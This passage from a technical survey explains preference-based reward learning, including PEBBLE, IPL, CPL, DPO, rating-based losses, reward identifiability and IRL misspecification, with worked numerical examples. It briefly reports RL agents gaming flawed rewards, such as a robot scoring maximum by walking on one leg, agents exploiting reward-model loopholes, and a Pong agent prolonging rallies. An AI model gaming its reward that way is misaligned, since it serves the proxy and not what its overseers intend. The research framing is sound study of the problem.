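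Because the reward keeps changing, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which improve the policy using its latest behaviour and so depend less on old reward predictions. For the robots, they also increased the bonus for random actions, because a policy that has settled on one behaviour may not explore again when the reward changes.

Early episode ends would reveal the task to the agent, so they were removed in Atari too, but in a different way. The game still restarts after the last life, but the agent gets no signal of this and experiences one continuous episode. When a program supplies the labels, it counts the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong, and the agent has to learn this penalty from comparisons. Removing the signal also avoids a second problem. Comparisons do not determine the reward's overall level, because adding the same constant to every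 step fits them equally well. If episodes could end early, a positive constant would make long episodes more attractive, and a negative one would make the agent seek a quick end.

### Reusing experience in PEBBLE

The policy-gradient algorithms discard each batch of experience after learning from it once. This wastes computation and human effort, because an agent that learns slowly needs supervision for longer. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, instead used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. However, the buffer contains rewards from old versions of the reward model. For example, the reward model might have given a robot's lunge forward 0.8 before people saw that it ended in a fall, and −0.3 afterwards, but SAC would still learn from the 0.8.

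PEBBLE fixes this by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, so each new answer affects all of the agent's stored experience. This takes some computation but no human time. The algorithm repeatedly asks a batch of questions, trains the reward model, relabels the whole buffer, and lets the agent act and learn until the next batch.

PEBBLE also changes the behaviour shown in the first questions. An untrained robot twitches at random, and people can hardly tell which of two twitches is better. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent therefore receives no human feedback and is instead rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. This reward is the logarithm of the distance from the current state to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the buffer. Before rescaling, it is 0.69 at a distance of 2 and −2.30 at a distance of 0.1. The agent learns to move in varied ways,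 which makes the first clips easier to judge, and SAC can reuse the experience later.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks with synthetic labels. With 1,400 comparisons, it performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the method of Christiano and colleagues with PPO, a newer policy-gradient algorithm, but with up to 2,100 comparisons it did not match PPO trained on the true reward. These separate baselines matter because PEBBLE's advantage could otherwise come entirely from SAC learning faster than PPO. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling improved performance substantially and pre-training improved it further.

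In trials of PEBBLE where the researchers gave the answers themselves, 50 comparisons were enough to teach Hopper a backflip. Christiano and colleagues had used 900, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole reduction to PEBBLE. In another trial, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, but it learned to walk on both when trained with 200 human comparisons.

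### Learning without a separate reward model

Other methods do not use a reward model. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which builds on one of them, defends this choice by noting that critics dispute the assumption that people judge clips by total reward, and that the reinforcement learning that follows reward learning is computationally difficult. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the policy trained on it.

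Inverse preference learning (IPL; Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) departs least from the standard method. It calculates the reward as IQ-Learn does, as Q minus the discounted value of the next state, and uses that reward in the Bradley-Terry probability. For example, suppose a person compares two clips of one step each. The first step has a Q of 2 and leads to a state with value 1.5, so with γ = 0.99 its reward is 0.52. The second has a Q of 1 and leads to a state with value 0.2, so its reward is 0.80. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is then 0.43, although its Q is higher. Training alternates between adjusting Q to fit people's preferences and improving the policy.

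The undetermined level of the reward is a more serious problem for IPL, because adding 1 to every reward raises Q by 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in this example. Q could therefore keep growing without improving the fit. IPL prevents this by penalizing the squared rewards. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score on one Hopper dataset fell from 74 to 10.

The IPL paper compared IPL with a standard reward model on eight datasets of recorded robot behaviour with human comparisons. By the paper's count, IPL did as well or better on six, and its results varied less between runs. It did clearly worse on one Hopper dataset, scoring 75 against the standard model's 103. IPL's implied reward and policy both change throughout training, which the paper identifies as a source of instability.

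Contrastive preference learning (CPL) removes Q as well. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) assume that people compare clips by regret, which is the return lost by not acting optimally from each state, rather than by return. Suppose a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal. One clip shows it walking towards the goal and another shows it walking away, and it arrives in neither. Both clips have a return of 0, so Bradley-Terry on returns predicts an even split, but a person would surely prefer the first. In CPL, each step adds its advantage under the best policy, Q(s, a) − V(s), to the clip's score.

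In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action equals a constant α times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy gives it. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) can therefore score a clip using the policy alone. With α = 1 and no discounting, the exponentiated score is the product of the probabilities of the clip's actions. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the two in another clip 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.4 and 0.2, so the predicted chance of preferring the first clip is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. Training fits the policy to the human preferences without reinforcement learning. Because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, the advantages have no undetermined constant.

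When there are few comparisons, many policies fit them equally well, including some that give high probability to actions that appear in no clip. CPL counters this by giving the rejected clip less weight in its loss, so the loss also falls when the policy makes both clips more likely.

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison for every two clips, CPL beat a reward-model baseline on five of the six tasks when the input was positions, and the two were about equal when the input was images. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for the baseline. A program labeled the comparisons by regret, which exactly matches CPL's assumption. Results with human labels were mixed, with CPL scoring 109 to the baseline's 89 on one Hopper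 dataset but 48 to its 72 on one walking dataset.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies a similar idea to language models. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of CPL in which each clip is one step long and both clips start from the same state. In DPO, the state is a prompt x and the action is a whole response y.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of training language models on a learned reward. The policy π should earn a high reward r(x, y) without moving far from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model before this training. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The best policy for this goal is

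π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it is as hard to compute as the partition function in IRL. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels in the Bradley-Terry probability, which needs only the difference between two rewards. What remains depends on the two policies alone, so a program can train π directly on the comparisons.

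For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in implied reward is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is only 0.535. Raising it to 0.731 requires a reward difference of 1, so the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow from its value under the reference by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference.

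Direct preference optimization (DPO), like reward-model training, makes larger updates when the model predicts the human's preference less well. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models could degenerate when they removed this weighting and only raised the preferred response's probability while lowering the other's. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on a reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's appeal to simpler code and more stable training.

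### What a reusable reward is still good for

A separate reward model can score behaviour that nobody has judged, so an agent can train for millions of steps from a few thousand human comparisons, including in situations that had no labels at the start. CPL and DPO in their basic forms learn only from the clips or responses in the dataset. This was a problem for Hejna and colleagues when they used datasets with just 100 or 500 human comparisons. Although CPL doesn't need a learned reward for each step, they first had to train a separate classifier to predict which of two whole clips a person would choose, then used it to label many more pairs for CPL.

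A reward model can also train a second agent, perhaps with a different body or in a changed environment. CPL's scores are poorly suited to this because they are logarithms of action probabilities, so they depend on the environment's dynamics as well as the goal, as in the basic version of AIRL. If a wall now blocks the usual route, the old scores still favour walking into it. IPL does let us calculate a reward, but from values that also depend on the training environment.

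DPO loses less, because its formula for r can score any response, including one from another model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The score can therefore rank responses to the same prompt but can't compare responses to different prompts. Calculating it requires running two full language models.

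### Alternatives to the binary loss

A comparison also doesn't show how much better one clip is, or whether either is good. One alternative is to ask for a numerical score for each clip. Christiano and colleagues tested this using a program that reported each clip's true total reward, and they trained the reward model to predict that total by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on robot tasks, probably because total rewards vary so widely in size that they are hard to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers had limited each reward to between −1 and 1, neither method was consistently better. In their experience, people were also less consistent when giving scores than when comparing clips.

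*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains a reward model on human ratings in a few ordered classes, such as "bad" (0), "neutral" (1) and "good" (2), using only their order. The method, R4, draws one trajectory from each class, predicts their returns and ranks them from lowest to highest, starting at 0. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the human ratings. For example, if the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 but the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

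R4 uses soft ranks, which vary smoothly with the predicted returns. Ordinary ranks cannot guide training because a small change in a predicted return usually leaves them unchanged, so the gradient is zero. For predicted returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

An earlier rating method by White and colleagues (2024) pulled the returns of all trajectories in a rating class towards the middle of a fixed interval, which can exclude the true reward. R4 lets returns within a class differ. Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's loss is lowest for exactly those rewards that give every higher-rated trajectory a higher return than every lower-rated one. The proof assumes error-free ratings and a network that can represent the true reward.

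Ratings can be efficient because each one implies many comparisons. A hundred ratings spread evenly over four classes imply 3,750 ordered pairs. These pairs are far from independent, and they are reliable only if the rater's standards stay the same. With simulated feedback, R4 learned faster than PEBBLE, two later comparison methods and the older rating method on three of six robot tasks, and reached higher final returns on four. Each method received the same number of answers, but a comparison requires watching two clips and a rating only one.

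Kharyal and colleagues also asked eight people to rate 100 clips in one or both of two tasks. The participants used between 4 and 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. R4 still outperformed the older rating method, but no one in the study made comparisons, so it cannot show whether ratings or comparisons yield more information for the same amount of a person's time. A question can also combine ratings and comparisons. In 2021, Wilde and colleagues had people mark how strongly they preferred one option and found that this produced a better learned reward than a plain choice did.

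## How much of the true reward can each kind of data reveal?

More data usually improves a learned reward, but no amount can distinguish between rewards that produce exactly the same data. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would determine the true reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the limits of identifiability for demonstrations and several kinds of comparison in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

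Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B, and always picks A. If we write a reward as a pair of numbers, with A's first, the choices are consistent with (1, 0), (100, 0) and even (0, 0), since an all-zero reward fits any behaviour. The demonstrations rule out (0, 1), but they don't show how much better A is than B, or whether it is better at all.

An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who always picks the best option. In the maximum-entropy model, an expert with rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, written (1, 0), picks A 73% of the time. With (100, 0) the expert almost always picks A, and with (0, 0) only half the time, so the frequency of A reveals the difference between the two rewards. But (1, 0) and (6, 5) produce the same frequency because the difference is the same.

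### Potential shaping

In tasks with several steps, two rewards can look very different and still lead to the same behaviour. The best-known case is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as it is 0 where the episode ends.

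For example, take a task with three states (start, detour and goal) and a discount factor of 0.9. From the start, the agent can go straight to the goal for a reward of 1, or go to the detour for 0 and then to the goal for 2. The detour has the higher return, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Now let the potential be 3 at the start, −10 at the detour and 0 at the goal.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
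|---|---|---|---|
| Start to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −2 |
| Start to detour | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) − 3 = −12 | −12 |
| Detour to goal | 2 | 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 | 12 |

The step to the detour now has a reward of −12, but the whole route returns −12 + 0.9 × 12 = −1.2, which still beats −2 for going straight to the goal. Both returns have fallen by 3, the potential of the start. The detour's potential cancels out because shaping adds its discounted value on arrival and subtracts the same amount on leaving. The detour therefore stays 0.8 ahead, and a noisy expert would choose it 69% of the time under either reward.

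Comparisons of short clips can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose one clip shows only the step from start to detour and the other only the step from start to goal. Under the original reward, a person following the Bradley-Terry model prefers the detour clip 27% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the goal clip's reward is 10 higher, so the person prefers the detour clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. Comparisons of complete runs from the start can't distinguish the rewards, because shaping changes both returns by the same amount.

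### The additive constant

A single correct strict preference rules out the all-zero reward, under which every pair of clips would tie. But comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, and that constant can change which policy is best if the agent can end the episode.

Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step and another 5 each time it bumps into a wall. The episode ends when the robot reaches the exit, 10 steps away, or after 100 steps. Leaving directly returns −10 and wandering until time runs out without hitting a wall returns −100, so the robot should leave. If we add 2 to the reward at every step, leaving returns 10 and wandering returns 100, so a robot trained on this reward would avoid the exit. Yet the change adds 10 points to every five-step clip. When two such clips are compared, each bump still makes a difference of 5 points,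 so the predicted answers stay the same.

Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the error. Without bumps, a five-step clip returns −5 and a ten-step clip −10 under the true reward, and they return 5 and 10 under the shifted reward. The shorter clip is therefore better under the true reward but worse under the shifted one. However, a person comparing them would have to count the extra steps against the longer clip, not just judge which clip looks more competent.

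In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is potential shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. For c = 2 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −20, and each step gains 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. This does not work in the maze because the potential has to be 0 at the exit.

### Order and size

Error-free comparisons of single outcomes reveal their order but not the size of the differences. If three outcomes are worth 0, 10 and 11, a person who never makes mistakes ranks them as if they were worth 0, 10 and 100. Suppose an agent can either take the middle outcome for certain or toss a coin between the best and the worst. The coin toss is worth 5.5 on average if the best outcome is worth 11, and 50 if it is worth 100. The agent should take the certain 10 in the first case and toss the coin in the second, but it can't tell from the ranking which case it is in.

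Longer clips sometimes reveal more about the relative sizes of rewards. A clip containing two outcomes worth 10 each has a return of 20, so it ranks above a clip with one outcome worth 11 but below a clip with one outcome worth 100. How much an error-free ranking reveals therefore depends on which combinations of events can occur in the environment.

Noisy answers can directly reveal the size of a difference in return. If people prefer one clip to another 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that their returns differ by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. People would therefore choose a clip with a return of 11 over one with a return of 10 in 73% of comparisons, but would choose a return of 10 over a return of 100 only about once in 10^39 comparisons. Skalse and colleagues thus conclude that a person who makes mistakes provides more information than one who doesn't.

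Whether the size of a reward gap can be inferred from how often people prefer one option depends heavily on the kind of mistakes they make. If people press the wrong key 10% of the time however large the gap, they prefer 11 to 10 as often as 100 to 10, so the frequencies can't be used to infer its size. Under other noise models they can, but the estimate depends on the model. Under Bradley-Terry, preferring one option 99.9% of the time implies a gap about 7 times as large as preferring it 73% of the time, but if people's errors in judging the gap follow a normal distribution, it is only about 5 times as large. Estimating the frequencies also requires many answers about the same pair or very similar ones, and a gap of 90 is far too large to measure this way.

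### What unlimited data leaves undetermined

Skalse and colleagues proved general versions of these results for environments with finitely many states and actions, assuming that people behave exactly as the model predicts. The last column of the table below refers to finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined | Enough for a best policy? |
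|---|---|---|
| An optimal expert's choices in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal | Yes |
| A noisy expert's choices in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is split among its possible results | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and the rewards for steps no run can reach | Yes |
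| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least the scale and the rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, also the relative sizes of rewards | Not always |
| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | At least the scale, the same shaping and the rewards for unreachable steps; the full extent is unknown | Not always |

The first row assumes that when several actions are tied for best, the expert takes each of them some of the time. Under this assumption, seeing the expert always pick A rules out the reward (0, 0), because A and B would then be tied and the expert would sometimes pick B. The rewards (1, 0) and (100, 0) both remain possible. Recorded runs also cover only the states that an optimal expert visits. Elsewhere the reward can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make leaving the expert's path worthwhile.

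Clip comparisons reveal so much in the third row because the theorem allows clips of any length, so a single step can be compared with an empty clip. This comparison shows whether the step's reward is above or below zero, which fixes the additive constant. Experiments usually compare clips of equal length, and Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of restricting clip length to future work.

Learning a reward that only identifies the best policy may not be enough, since reinforcement learning often fails to find that policy. Suppose the true rewards for three actions are 10, 9 and 0, but the learned rewards are 10, 0 and 9. An optimal expert always chooses the first action, which fits both sets of rewards. But an agent that settles for the second-best action under the learned rewards earns a true reward of 0 instead of 9. A noisy expert's choices avoid this problem because they determine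 how all policies rank.

Using a reward learned from demonstrations in another environment is riskier. Suppose pressing a button leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 10 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for X and 10 for Y. The expert can't control which state results, so the decision to press the button reveals only the average. If the button in a new environment leads to X 90% of the time, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that where the probabilities of an action's results change, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can have any average value in the new environment. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on the next state. Noisy clip comparisons avoid this problem in principle, because people can compare a clip that ends in X with one that ends in Y.

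### Both kinds of data need a model of how people choose

All these results assume a known relationship between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. A person who always picks A over B may have a rational planner and a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. The same behaviour fits a planner that always picks the worst option, with a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B, or a planner that picks A regardless of the reward.

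For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result of Everitt and colleagues to show that this ambiguity can lead to high regret (lost return). Whatever policy an agent follows, there is a possible reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

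When many explanations fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. But adding a few lines to that description produces a useless explanation, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Simplicity therefore favours explanations like this at least as much as sensible ones. It also can't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite, because a short program can reverse both the planner and the reward.

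Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

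Answering a comparison is also behaviour, so preference data has the same problem. A person might prefer a clip of a robot walking towards its goal. If people judge clips by return, the walking itself must be rewarding, but if they judge by regret, the reward may come only at the goal. The answers alone don't show which way people judge.

In practice, researchers avoid the impossibility result by assuming that people usually choose what is better for them, which rules out the reversed reward. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions are needed. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The theorem does not establish how accurate an assumption has to be.

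### How wrong can the model be?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes that the expert is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, as in maximum-entropy IRL. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value under the best policy and β sets how consistent the choices are. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determined which errors in these models still lead to a reward with the same best policies as the true reward.

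The optimality model tolerates no error, but the Boltzmann model tolerates any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the learned reward must also rank all other policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β, and the maximum-entropy model only a wrong weight on the randomness bonus. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same conditions for the Boltzmann model.

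None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Even a small error in either can have a large effect, contrary to what Skalse and Abate first presumed. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. They proved that an error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

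The detour example shows how this can happen. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.91, but the algorithm assumes 0.9. A potential of 100 at the detour and 0 elsewhere gives a reward of 90 for going to the detour and −98 for going on to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, this route returns 90 − 88.2 = 1.8, which is more than the reward of 1 for going straight to the goal, so the algorithm accepts this reward as an explanation of the expert's detour. But with a discount factor of 0.91, the detour returns only 90 − 89.18 = 0.82, so going straight to the goal is better. The error of 0.01 matters because it is multiplied by the potential, which can be arbitrarily large. Estimates of how people discount future rewards vary by much more than 0.01.

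Skalse and Abate also found that a small change in the observed behaviour can lead to a very different reward under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. These worst-case results show that a bad reward can fit the data, but not that an algorithm will choose it. For example, an algorithm that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to return 90 and −98. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

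### Demonstrators who are imperfect or still learning

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume a limit on how far each of several demonstrators falls below the best possible return, instead of modeling their mistakes in detail. They keep every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. A new demonstrator can remove rewards from this set but not add any, and is certain to remove some if they show enough new behavior and their limit is low enough.

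Kim and colleagues give two bounds on how far the truly optimal behaviour can fall short under any reward that remains. The first is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are low. The second requires the demonstrators to cover the task well enough that at least one would exceed its own limit under any seriously wrong reward, but it doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator.

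Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the learned reward, the optimal behaviour fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. For maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits one reward to all the recordings, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal. Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum-entropy IRL, and another method that learns from rankings of demonstrators, can keep a fixed error even when their own first bound is arbitrarily small.

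However, someone has to choose the limits, and limits that are too low can exclude the true reward. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them. The limits also don't exclude a reward that is equal everywhere, because all behaviour scores equally under it. Kim and colleagues therefore select the remaining reward that most separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor policy.

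People may also still be learning the task while a program watches them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) first considers a learner whose average loss per step, compared with acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. In a task with a single state, a program can predict that the learner's last action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following these predictions loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does. If the learner loses at most 100 over 10,000 steps, the program loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per step.

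But no program is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards from watching such a learner. Someone who picks the same action from the start may value only that action or value all actions equally, and further observation won't show which is true.

The result is better for a learner who chooses according to the Boltzmann model and whose reward estimates become accurate over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a program can then recover the rewards from how often the learner takes each action, up to an additive constant, which the program sets by fixing the rewards' sum. For example, if β is 1 and the rewards sum to zero, a learner who takes two actions 73% and 27% of the time gives estimates of 0.5 and −0.5. The guarantee is weaker when some actions are rare. In tasks with several states, the program recovers the long-term value of each action instead of its immediate reward. The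 learner also has to keep making mistakes in the proportions the model predicts, even after learning the true rewards, because a person who eventually stops making mistakes would reveal only the best action.

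## Why might comparisons scale better than demonstrations?

With unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, noisy comparisons reveal more of the true reward than demonstrations. Real data are limited, so the practical case for comparisons depends mostly on what people can provide and what a program can compute as tasks get harder.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), makes that case most fully. It proposes training a reward model on human feedback to learn the goal, then using reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that achieves it. Leike and colleagues assume that a program can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They don't claim that the approach is certain to work, and they accept demonstrations as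 one form of feedback. But their doubts about relying on demonstrations, together with the work of Christiano and colleagues, give five reasons to expect comparisons to scale better.

### People can judge what they cannot do

Someone who demonstrates a task has to solve the credit assignment problem of knowing which actions lead to a good result. A Go player, for example, has to know which moves win the match, but a judge only has to see who won. The reinforcement learning algorithm then determines which moves were responsible. People can therefore train an agent to do things they can't do themselves.

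Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from computer science. Suppose a traveller wants a round trip that visits each of 20 towns exactly once, and only some pairs of towns have a road between them. There are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, and every known method for finding one that uses only existing roads takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking a proposed trip takes only 20 look-ups. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. The analogy is loose, because a person watching a clip has no guaranteed way to judge it correctly.

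Some tasks are also no easier to judge than to do. Checking a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as answering the question, although Leike and colleagues expect this to change if the answer comes with an explanation. Machine code is too technical for most people to judge. The effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem may take years to appear. A novel is hard to judge because someone has to read all of it. Short clips, by contrast, may leave out the context a judge needs. Christiano and colleagues suggest this as one reason their agent never got past the first level of Qbert when people supplied the labels.

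For tasks that people can't judge alone, the agenda proposes recursive reward modelling. People first train assistants on narrower tasks, such as summarising a plot or checking grammar, and then use these assistants to help judge an agent that writes novels. This requires each assistant's task to be easier than the task it helps to evaluate. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one stage to the next.

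The argument for comparisons works well for a backflip, whose quality anyone can see in two seconds, but it is much weaker for work that only experts can assess. For such work, an expert's demonstration may be better evidence, because a program can learn from it without anyone scoring it.

### Imitators and the demonstrator's level

Even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it imitates. Leike and colleagues note that when imitators do outperform people, they typically do so by carrying out human sequences of actions faster and more consistently. An agent trained on comparisons can keep improving as long as its judges can recognise an improvement.

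This limit applies to behavioural cloning and GAIL, which aim to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, but inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can allow for a demonstrator who makes mistakes. In the earlier maximum-entropy example with three trajectories, the demonstrator's average return was 1.575. A program that infers the returns from how often the demonstrator chose each trajectory can train an agent to always take the best one, which earns 2. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' grid experiment, an agent could learn to use 20 portals from demonstrators who each knew only one.

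But IRL can correct only the mistakes that its model of the demonstrator allows for. Random slips are fairly easy to handle, because good actions are still the most common ones. If every driver brakes too late before a bend, however, the program will probably infer that late braking is desirable. Researchers have relaxed the assumption of a fully rational demonstrator in particular ways, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out a method that works without any assumptions about people's errors.

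An agent that learns from demonstrations can outperform the demonstrator, but this requires a good model of the demonstrator's errors. With comparisons, the agent has to happen on a better behaviour and a judge has to notice that it is better. For example, a judge who sees a driving agent brake earlier can prefer that behaviour, even if no driver has ever demonstrated it. Judges have biases too, though, and a reward model will learn them.

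Leike and colleagues also object that IRL assumes people are simply pursuing their own reward, when doing so can be a slow way to communicate what they want. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so in one sentence, but to show this to an IRL program, they would have to make the coffee themselves for several days.

### Two options or every possible behaviour

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one formula for both kinds of data. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. A grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour. For example, a person watching a robot can switch it off or leave it alone. Switching it off corresponds to the robot's trajectory so far, followed by standing still. Leaving it alone corresponds to the trajectory that the robot was going to complete. The probability that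 the person chooses option c is

P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in C.

Here r(ψ(c)) is the return of the behaviour corresponding to choice c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In a comparison, C contains only two clips, so fitting a reward is ordinary classification, and with β = 1 the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have produced, so the formula becomes the maximum-entropy likelihood, which has an enormous normalising sum.

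Comparisons also give the program an exact record of what the person rejected, because the person has seen both clips. A demonstrator's options are implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the program may get them wrong. Suppose a person guides a robot the long way round a building because they don't know about a side door. If the program counts the door as one of their options, it will infer that they had a reason to avoid it.

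However, only the reward-fitting step is ordinary classification. The agent still has to learn a policy from a changing reward, which is also a difficulty in adversarial imitation. The problem should be milder with comparisons, because the reward changes less as new labels become rarer, whereas a discriminator has to keep adapting to the agent's behaviour.

Newer imitation methods such as SQIL and IQ-Learn also avoid training a discriminator or summing over all trajectories. SQIL fixes the reward in advance, and IQ-Learn calculates it from the Q-function. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) compares a demonstration with the agent's recorded trajectories instead of with all possible behaviours. It assumes only that the demonstration is better than anything the agent does. Suppose the reward model predicts a return of 3 for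 the demonstration and returns of 1, 1 and 0 for the agent's trajectories. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the demonstration is 20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.76. The program can calculate this exactly because the denominator has only four terms.

Brown and colleagues report that their method, using only demonstrations, generally outperformed a deep version of maximum-entropy IRL and an adversarial method, and at worst matched them. The demonstrators were trained programs. The method's assumption also applies to the agent's future behaviour, so it becomes false if the agent outperforms the demonstrator.

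Computation is therefore a weaker reason to prefer comparisons than it was in 2017. The more lasting advantage is that the program doesn't have to guess which alternatives the person considered.

### Feedback that follows the agent

Recorded demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered. Comparisons of the agent's latest clips cover the situations it is in now, including those caused by its mistakes. If the agent exploits a loophole in the reward model, people can see this and prefer other clips. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

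Demonstrators can also label the states that the agent visits with the actions it should take, as in DAgger. This feedback is more specific than a comparison. If an agent drives off the road in two clips, a comparison identifies only the less bad clip, while DAgger's expert shows which way to steer.

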